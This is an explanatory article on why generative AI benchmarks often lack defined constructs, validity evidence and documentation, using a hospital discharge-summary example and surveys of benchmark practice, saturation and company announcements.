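# Missing methods and documentation in generative AI benchmarks

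## What a benchmark measures and what its documentation should say

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many people use to compare AI models. Benchmarks for generative AI test models that produce open-ended output, such as text, code, images or actions, instead of picking from fixed labels. Researchers use the scores to track progress, and companies and governments consult them when deciding what to adopt or regulate. People who use scores in these ways assume that the scores are evidence about an ability or a risk beyond the tasks.

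That assumption often lacks support, according to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025). The paper argues that the race to keep up with new models made measurement design an afterthought, and that many benchmarks came out early with little method or documentation. Anyone who then needs a metric has many benchmarks to choose from but no good way to tell whether any of them fits. The paper is about measuring unfairness, but Keller, Steed and Bergman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), make a similar complaint about AI evaluation in general. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, they write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*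 described consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task within a benchmark. The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number, called the score. An evaluation harness is the software that prompts the model, collects its outputs and scores them. Item-level data are the model's results on each item, and a headline score is the average of those results.

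The construct is the abstract property, such as reasoning or fairness, that the benchmark's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to show how the parts fit together. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items are grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the model's short answer exactly matches the correct one. It is an inference to conclude that a model can reason mathematically because it answered these problems, and most disputes about benchmarks are about that inference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who confuse the metric with the quality it stands for can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

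Even a well-made benchmark becomes less useful over time. Its items or answers can get into a model's training data (contamination), so a high score may reflect memorization. The best models can also score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them (saturation).

### Four steps from an idea to a score

Truong and colleagues divide measurement into four steps: state the context, define the construct explicitly, turn the definition into tasks and scoring rules, and apply them. They take the scheme from *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from political science. To illustrate these steps, suppose a hospital wants to know whether a generative model can summarise discharge letters faithfully, so that family doctors can read a short account of a patient's stay.

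To state the context, the hospital fills in a template from Chouldechova and colleagues: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. The hospital measures the share of faithful summaries among those the model writes for letters from its general medical wards. The choice of population can greatly change the result. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use will badly overestimate the rate if they sample from deliberate attempts to provoke stereotyping.

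Next, the hospital has to decide what "faithful" means, a step the literature calls systematisation. A summary can contradict the letter, assert something the letter does not support, or leave out something important. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn intensive care, sorts errors into the same types. A true statement that is not in the letter is factually correct but unfaithful under the definition in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer literature. The hospital chooses a narrow definition, in which a summary is faithful if the letter supports every statement in it, and counts omissions separately.

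The next step is operationalisation, which means turning the definition into tasks and scoring rules. The hospital takes 200 letters as its items, writes a prompt, and chooses a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The judge splits each summary into single statements and checks whether the letter supports each one. A summary fails if any statement is unsupported, and the metric is the share of summaries that pass. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, so two clinicians also grade 40 of the summaries.

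If 170 of the 200 summaries pass, the score is 85 per cent. If the letters are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. This interval accounts only for the random sampling of letters, not for a bad definition or a careless judge, either of which could move the score much further.

Now suppose the hospital asks the judge whether each summary is "faithful" without defining the word. Model A adds unsupported statements to 10 of its 200 summaries and leaves important facts out of 60 others. Model B adds unsupported statements to 30 and leaves important facts out of 20 others. If the judge counts only unsupported statements, A wins by 95 per cent to 85. If it also counts omissions, B wins by 75 per cent to 65. A reader of the results would see only one of these rankings and could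 not tell whether the judge had counted omissions.

Studies of this task suggest that the choice matters in practice. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Flemish clinicians checked summaries of 30 altered discharge letters, and missing information was the most common error. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians at Stanford named three key facts that each patient's summary must contain. GPT-4o, working from a single prompt, included 48 per cent of them. Contradictions were rarer, at 10 to 25 per cent across the systems tested. Newer models may well do better on both counts, but an evaluator still has to decide which errors "faithful" covers. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Dutch clinicians instead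 rated completeness, correctness and conciseness.

The omission is common outside medicine. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose makers defined stereotypes only at a high level. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

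### Why open-ended output is harder to score

A classifier that sorts letters into "urgent" and "routine" is easy to mark, because each label can be checked against an answer key. A summary has no such key, because two good doctors would summarise the same letter in different words and with different emphasis. Older automatic metrics count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, and Deschepper and colleagues note that these metrics correlate poorly with expert judgement in clinical work. Language models used as judges take meaning into account but make other errors. In the pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, they detected significant shortcomings but frequently confused the criteria they had to apply.

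A small change to the prompt can also change the summary, and so can the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. According to NAAIMES, outputs vary somewhat even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. The 85 per cent therefore describes a model used with a particular prompt and settings.

General-purpose models are also difficult to benchmark because no single sample of tasks represents all their uses. A classifier performs one task, while people use the same generative model for discharge letters, computer code and wedding speeches. What counts as a good result also depends on the setting. Truong and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1 per cent of the time, which might be tolerable in a general assistant but disqualifying in mental health support.

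One way around this is to ask only questions with short, checkable answers, and benchmark makers often do. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3 per cent used exact matching for at least part of the score. The risk is that evaluators come to favour whatever a machine can mark easily, and NAAIMES tells them to weigh this before automating any grading.

### Validity and reliability

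Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for tests of attributes that no one can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies it to AI because benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract things indirectly. Validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, a point that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A score on the hospital's 200 letters might support the conclusion "this model summarises our medical letters faithfully" and give no support to "this model understands medicine".

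Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds. One is content validity, which is how fully the items represent the construct. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. A 1982 assessment found that the inventory captured six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression, covered two more only in part, and missed agitation entirely. If all 200 letters concerned uncomplicated pneumonia, the hospital's benchmark would also leave out part of its construct.

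Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that scores do not track things unrelated to the construct. Wallach and colleagues cite a case where results on mathematics tasks correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. The hospital's pass rate has a similar problem. It partly measures brevity, because a one-line summary contains so few statements that it can hardly fail.

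A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test. Alaa and colleagues propose checking whether a model's accuracy on MedQA, a benchmark of exam-style medical questions, predicts its accuracy in diagnosing similar patients from real hospital records. For the letters, one could check whether scores predict how often family doctors later have to correct a summary.

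Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble real use. Tidy letters written for the benchmark would lack the abbreviations and pasted-in laboratory results of real ones. According to Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, ecological validity and content validity are the kinds of validity a reader can best judge from the dataset alone. They worked with social workers in US schools who use chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers. A test prompt is less realistic if it describes a classroom scene these workers would never encounter, or if it is too simple for them to ask a chatbot about.

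Reliability is a separate matter. It is the degree to which repeating a measurement under similar conditions gives the same result. Low reliability scatters scores at random, while low validity pushes them off target in a consistent direction. A judge that always passes short summaries could return 85 per cent on every run and be wrong every time. (The word has another sense in AI. Princeton University researchers, commenting on CAISI's draft guidance, point to a US government definition of reliability as performing as required without failure. That is a property of the system under test.)

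Researchers often report reliability between graders as Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because two graders who each say "yes" at random four times in five will agree 68 per cent of the time. The median kappa between pairs of Flemish clinicians was only 0.36. Agreement was higher among the Stanford physicians, where one physician's verdicts agreed with the majority of the other six at a kappa of 0.67. A panel of ten model judges agreed with the majority of all seven physicians at 0.81.

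The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the Stanford question, whether a particular fact was in the summary, was much narrower. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently, but they leave things out. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect the omission of a fact that no clinician listed beforehand. The narrower question may therefore have improved reliability partly by reducing content validity.

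### What the documentation covers

Methodological documentation is the published record of what a benchmark measures, how its makers built it, how to run and score it, and what its scores do not show. Wallach and colleagues ask that every measurement come with an explicit definition of what is being measured, the instruments used, and an account of how validity was tested. NAAIMES also asks for the details of each run, including full logs of the outputs from the tested model and the judge. A usable record for the discharge letters would look something like this.

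| What to record | In the discharge-letter benchmark |
|---|---|
| Purpose and population | Comparing models that draft summaries for family doctors; general medical wards of one hospital |
| Construct | The letter supports every statement in the summary; omissions counted separately |
| Items | Source and dates of the 200 letters, method of selection, changes made for privacy, whether the letters are public |
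| Running conditions | Model version and provider, exact prompt, temperature, harness version, number of runs per letter |
| Scoring | Judge model and its instructions, the one-error pass rule, the formula for the final score |
| Evidence of quality | Judge's agreement with the two clinicians, margin of error, tests of validity |
| Item-level data | Every summary, with the judge's verdict on each statement |
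| Limits | No evidence about other wards, other languages or the quality of medical advice; very short summaries pass too easily |

A complete record does not make a benchmark valid. The hospital could publish every line of this table and its metric could still reward brevity, though an outsider who read the pass rule would have a fair chance of spotting the flaw. Conversely, a hospital might choose its letters carefully, define faithfulness well, check the judge thoroughly, and then publish only "85 per cent". The number could be sound, but a second hospital would have no way to confirm that, run the same test on another model, or tell whether the result applies to its own letters.

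## Why measurement design fell behind model development

Researchers give four explanations for weak benchmarks in general: models improve too fast, new tests are rewarded more than sound ones, general ability is hard to define, and benchmark makers lack know-how. All four could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A checklist will help benchmark makers who don't know the rules, but it will do little for those who know them and gain nothing by following them.

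### Models that outgrow their tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built it because models already scored above 90 per cent on popular tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The best model scored 8.3 per cent when the test was released in early 2025. By 12 February 2026 the top score was 48.4 per cent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). A test like this may stop being useful by the time a team has spent a year validating it.

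In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get R, then computed a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or above. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old.

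The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of each benchmark's number of items instead of the actual number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 92 per cent on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90 per cent, the saturation index is 0.93 (very high) with the square root but 0.09 (low) with all 1,000 items. When the researchers tried the full number of items, only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92).

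Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the count, and they suggest that careful design is worthwhile. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger benchmarks also seemed to last longer, but this is partly because the formula includes the number of items.

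Lack of time is also a poor excuse for leaving out information that takes minutes to publish, such as a prompt. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, found that 38.2 per cent of 672 programming benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 lacked prompts or other information needed to reproduce the results.

### What a new benchmark earns its makers

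Perhaps nobody gets much credit for publishing the prompt. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorted the complaints into nine groups:

- poor data collection and documentation
- weak construct validity
- neglect of social context
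- narrow scope
- commercial and competitive pressures
- gaming of scores
- benchmarks that become standards through citation rather than quality
- saturation
- risks that nobody can foresee

The review repeatedly discusses how research is rewarded. Machine learning researchers give work on datasets less status than work on models. One reviewed paper describes an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating well and publishing new models. Developers often launch a benchmark together with a model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark can become a standard by accident. But of 3,765 benchmarks in another reviewed study, only a small minority found wide use. A team that validates its benchmark before release therefore spends months on something that few people will probably ever run.

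The review is better evidence of what critics say than of how common the faults are. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper and followed its citations outward. They kept publications whose main purpose was criticism and generally left out those that introduced new benchmarks.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a paper by the makers of a mental health benchmark, acknowledges that evaluations can bring publicity and funding, especially when they appear alongside a new model. A company can use such a launch to signal that it is ahead, particularly if it has tuned the model to the test. *The Benchmark Trap* attributes the overselling of benchmark results to economic and political motives, but presents this as a plausible assumption rather than a finding.

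Publication patterns are consistent with the incentive explanation but don't prove it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, shows that the number of new benchmarks rose 307 per cent in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4 and public attention surged. It classes 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale. We would expect this pattern if benchmark makers were rewarded at publication, but also if they moved on after seeing models saturate their tests.

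For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected much more detailed data on how companies use benchmarks. They read the announcements for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned and classified each by what its makers said it measured, to compare this with the companies' descriptions.

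Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent in a single release. Someone who wants to compare two companies' models will often find few tests in common. Even the most popular benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

Companies also make many of the tests. Among the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39.0 per cent at universities. For benchmarks from 2025, the figures were 49.3 and 33.0 per cent. Developers helped to create 36 of the benchmarks that they used on their own models, and just over half of those dated from 2025. Part of this rise may come from how benchmarks were selected, because a benchmark from 2025 could enter the data only if a company adopted it within months, which is easiest for the company that made it.

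Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements more as "narrative devices" to tell a story of progress than as standard instruments. Their best evidence is that companies describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 per cent of announcements presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI switched its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions whose makers wanted to study how people can supervise a model when they cannot easily check its answers. Companies now cite it as a measure of the model's ability.

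Known errors do not seem to deter companies from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 per cent of the exam's mentions in the announcements came after that report. The exam was only a few months old at the time, so its use might have grown even faster without the criticism. Still, the companies had time to react, and many kept citing it.

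The study covers only release announcements from a single year. It excludes model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests. This helps explain why none of the 231 benchmarks concerned safety or bias. Announcements are also advertising, so the benchmarks in them can be expected to serve that purpose. The data are good evidence that marketing gives developers a reason to choose flattering tests, but weaker evidence that it causes bad test design, since a company can advertise with a sound test as easily as with a poor one.

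### General ability has no agreed definition

Benchmarks were once much easier to interpret. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the common task framework, which researchers at IBM and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted from the 1980s. Teams received the same training data, competed on the same task, and submitted their systems to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. The tasks were practical, such as transcribing speech or translating text, so people broadly knew what a good result meant.

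Later benchmarks kept the competition but had much vaguer goals. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, came to stand for visual understanding in general, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, for language understanding. Neither team started from a theory of the ability. The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words compiled in another field for other purposes. The GLUE team informally asked colleagues for proposals, received 30, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward file formats and whether existing models left room for improvement.

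Raji and colleagues accept that doing well on all the GLUE tasks shows that a model can generalise across them, but deny that it shows the model understands language. Microsoft was less careful in January 2021, when it described a result on GLUE's successor as "an important milestone toward general AI".

The paper takes its title from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Adding more rooms would not make the claim true, and Raji and colleagues think that adding more tasks to a general benchmark is just as futile. They would use benchmarks only for concrete tasks and study broad abilities in other ways, such as analysing a model's errors or writing test cases designed to make it fail.

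Developers have not followed that advice. Baack and colleagues closely examined five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5 per cent of announcements. All five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. Their coverage is also uneven: GPQA Diamond is 90 per cent chemistry and physics, and 41 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics.

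Even benchmarks for well-defined tasks have serious faults, which suggests that the lack of a definition is not the main problem. Programming is a fair test of this, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In their survey, Cao and colleagues found faults in programming benchmarks that have little to do with the meaning of "programming ability": 46 per cent had no quality check, 79.8 per cent took no account of contamination, and 67.1 per cent either left duplicate items in or did not mention removing them.

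A missing definition better explains why arguments about validity are missing. Bean and colleagues found a justification for the claim to measure something important in only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed. The missing definition may also explain why researchers keep building new tests instead of settling on a few. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and similar data. About a third of the papers used none of the ten most common benchmarks. These were research papers, not product announcements, so company marketing cannot be the only reason researchers use so many different benchmarks.

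### Do benchmark makers know what to do?

BetterBench, a 2024 scheme for scoring benchmarks, assumes that developers do not know what a good benchmark needs. Cao and colleagues looked into this with a questionnaire. All 49 respondents agreed that benchmark makers should have a checklist. But 16 per cent did not know that they needed to clean noisy data, and more than 40 per cent did not know that the experimental setup could affect whether others can reproduce a result.

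So some of the ignorance is real, but it does not look large enough to account for the faults. Most respondents knew about cleaning data, while nearly half of the benchmarks had gone through no quality check at all. The two figures describe different people and somewhat different practices, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest that a fair number of makers know better than they act. (It also costs nothing to tell a questionnaire that checklists are a good idea.)

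The trend over time is more encouraging than Cao and colleagues suggest. They stress that flawed benchmarks keep multiplying despite published guidance. Nearly as many benchmarks ignored code coverage (how much of a program its tests exercise) in 2025 alone as in the previous ten years combined. But researchers also produced far more benchmarks in 2025, and a larger proportion paid attention to data quality. The number with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. Growing awareness or stricter reviewers could explain this pattern.

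The missing knowledge has existed in educational and psychological testing for decades. Test designers in those fields have to show that differences in scores come from the trait they are measuring, and not from chance or irrelevant differences between test takers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that this obligation also produces clear definitions, because designers cannot gather such evidence until they agree on what the trait is. Most benchmark papers come from machine learning, where no such obligation exists. The lack of know-how is therefore partly a result of incentives, since nobody has had to learn these methods.

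### The comparison with cars, aircraft and medicines

Transport, aerospace and medicine have been through something similar. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from them: measure how products perform in real use, keep refining the measurements, and fund institutions that can do the work.

The car industry at first blamed accidents on drivers, and the remedies were driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, so attention turned to how well cars protected people in a crash, or "crashworthiness". In Europe this idea later grew to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The United States set up a national road safety agency only after a 1966 law that the campaigner Ralph Nader and others had pushed for. Nader, who was not a neutral source, credited the agency's enforcement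 of standards with saving more than 150,000 lives by 1985.

Aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies, and drug companies test new medicines in stages. Regulators keep monitoring medicines after they go on sale. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped doctors discover heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Most AI benchmarks have no such database, so benchmark makers rarely find out whether a good score predicted good performance.

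This history weakens two of the explanations. Engineers did not need a settled definition of crashworthiness to start measuring it, and scientists improved their idea of temperature while improving thermometers. Carmakers also had decades to develop better safety tests, so a shortage of time is unlikely to have held them back.

The comparison is less convincing for general-purpose models. A car has one main job, and everybody agrees on what a fatal crash is. A drug company seeks approval for particular uses of a product that then stays the same for years. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that developers design generative models without a fixed purpose, and that a model's effects on a person may change over a long series of conversations. Medicine has some experience with open-ended use, because doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions they aren't officially approved for, but on a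 much smaller scale.

It works better for a defined product. A tool that only summarises discharge letters has one task, known users and recognisable failures. The hospital could log family doctors' corrections much as regulators log drug side effects.

The cost of running benchmarks may be a fifth explanation. Researchers could run GLUE on a laptop within a few hours. Running HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Repeating the runs to check reliability multiplies that cost. In Cao and colleagues' survey, 66.1 per cent of the benchmarks reported results from a single run.

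### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies count faults, and all of the explanations predict faults. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change one condition while the others stay roughly the same.

If a conference began to require evidence of validity, researchers could compare its benchmark papers from before and after the change, using a similar conference with no such rule as a control. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has renamed its benchmark track and may allow this comparison if its acceptance criteria changed at the same time. A quick improvement in the papers would be evidence against the speed of model development and the difficulty of defining general ability as the main causes of the lag, because the new rule would change neither.

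To separate the effect of know-how from that of incentives, researchers could give a checklist to a random half of the teams starting work on a benchmark, with no reward for using it. If those teams produced clearly better benchmarks than the others, lack of know-how would have been a large part of the problem. A new rule would not separate the two, because it changes incentives and also teaches people what to do.

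Comparing narrow and broad benchmarks made by the same team in the same year would show the role of difficulty. If the speed of model development is a cause, makers should do more validation when models are improving slowly on a task, and the second edition of a long-lived benchmark should correct the faults of the first.

An easier way to start would be to take the omissions already recorded in a survey like Cao and colleagues' and estimate how much time, money and expertise it would have taken to avoid each one. If experienced teams leave out the prompt as often as beginners do, ignorance and lack of time are not very believable reasons.

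## The case for validating a benchmark before release

Researchers who favor validating a benchmark before release argue that its scores support no definite conclusion about reasoning, fairness or safety until its makers have defined the construct it is meant to measure and gathered evidence that links the scores to that construct. They regard a benchmark as a measuring instrument that should be tested before people rely on it.

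### Roots in psychological testing

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. Its main new idea was construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea with an imaginary example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

In one example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if the test's maker claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over a failed exam. More evidence can separate the two explanations. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how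 tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would produce that pattern, and ambition probably would not.

Contamination makes a high score on a mathematics benchmark ambiguous in the same way.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this thinking to AI in a 2021 paper on fairness. According to Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. In their 2025 position paper, Wallach, Jacobs and colleagues extend the argument to what generative AI can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. They argue that AI researchers could learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology, democracy and media bias.

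### The step between a word and a test

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers usually skip systematisation and go straight from a word to a test. For example, the quick way for a company to measure how often its chatbot demeans social groups is to show outputs to crowdworkers and ask which ones are demeaning.

In the slower way, the company first chooses groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then looks at research on how demeaning language works and lists patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. The measurement is the total number of times these patterns occur. Only after this, the company decides whether linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers should do the counting.

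The list lets people who cannot read scoring code join the argument. A disabled reader might object that it omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". The quick method does not produce a list that readers could check in this way.

Technical concepts need the same treatment. Whether a model repeats its training data word for word matters for privacy and copyright. To measure this, someone has to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whether a translation counts, and whether to include text that only a determined attacker could extract. Two laboratories that make different choices could report very different rates for the same model.

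Makers can validate a benchmark even if the concept it measures stays contested, as many of these concepts may. Education researchers alone have several rival definitions of mathematical reasoning. Validation requires the makers to pick a definition and publish it, so that a reader who rejects the definition knows to disregard the score.

Cronbach and Meehl also reply, more hopefully, that a vague concept can be a good place to start. In their example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer at first only roughly matched people's sense of what felt hot. But observers agreed on the height, and it revealed new regularities, such as the constant melting point of a material.

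The first reply seems stronger when applied to AI. Thermometer makers could check their work against melting points, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, but fairness has no obvious equivalent.

### An unstated assumption in a fairness metric

Truong and colleagues analyze three metrics for stereotyping to show what can happen when nobody writes the definition down. One is Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020. To use this metric, an evaluator asks a model to complete the sentence "My friend is a baker and we" fifty times, then does the same with "accountant". A second model scores how positive each completion sounds. In one example, a cheerful sentence about the baker scores 0.97 and a sentence about the accountant's problems scores 0.17. The evaluator treats a large distance between the two full sets of scores as a sign of unfair treatment.

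To examine the metric, Truong and colleagues use a definition of fairness from political philosophy. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for any two groups s and s′ and any level of d. Here b is the benefit or harm that people receive, which in this case is the tone of the sentence, and F is its distribution. The groups differ in traits that should make no difference, such as gender. The letter d stands for anything that can justify a difference, such as need or merit. The formula requires equal treatment only between people with the same d.

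An evaluator who uses this definition has to decide where each trait belongs. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias compares people by gender, country of origin and occupation, and it treats all three as traits that should make no difference, which leaves d empty. The unstated assumption is that every group and occupation warrants equally positive sentences.

That is debatable for occupations, because jobs differ in pay, hours and working conditions. If a model writes gloomier sentences about night cleaners than about accountants, the difference may reflect prejudice or a harder job. If working conditions belong in d, cleaners and accountants have different values of d, and the formula does not require their sentences to sound alike. The distance between those sentences would then not be evidence of unfairness.

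The metric's makers could defend their choice by arguing that a sentence about what two friends do together has little to do with wages, so perhaps its tone should not depend on the friend's job. But readers can judge that defence only if the makers offer it. Truong and colleagues also found no explanation of how the makers chose the occupations or the ten countries.

Truong and colleagues analyzed concepts and did not rescore any models, so they do not show how often the assumption changes a result. But they cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which metrics that allow for justified differences contradicted popular fairness benchmarks, which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

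### How often the evidence is missing

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence that these gaps are common. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

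Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41 per cent of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model had beaten another by luck.

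The papers did better on evidence of validity, which just over half offered, but the reviewers required little. They accepted, for example, a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. They took all their items from easily available data in 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, and some of their items in another 27.0 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

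From these findings, Bean and colleagues derive eight recommendations. They try them out on GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems.

| Recommendation | What makers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Give a precise definition, state what it excludes, and measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but no separate measures of reading comprehension and reasoning |
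| Measure only the construct | Control for other skills, such as following a strict answer format | Arithmetic slips can hide good reasoning; scoring could do the arithmetic instead |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of possible tasks and include variations in wording | Varied problems with human checks, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what comes from older tests and compare the results | All problems are new |
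| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks and hold some items back | No items held back; models do much worse on similar new problems |
| Use statistics | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyse errors | Find out how models fail, and whether another skill is to blame | No analysis |
| Justify validity | Explain every choice from the definition to the score | Comparison with older problem sets, but no account of how the problems relate to reasoning in general |

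Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with using it as a test of logical reasoning.

The review's keyword search found only papers with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, those in specialist journals, and everything after 2024. The automated screening matched human judgement fairly well in a trial on 50 papers (an F1 score of 84 per cent), but nobody knows which suitable papers it excluded.

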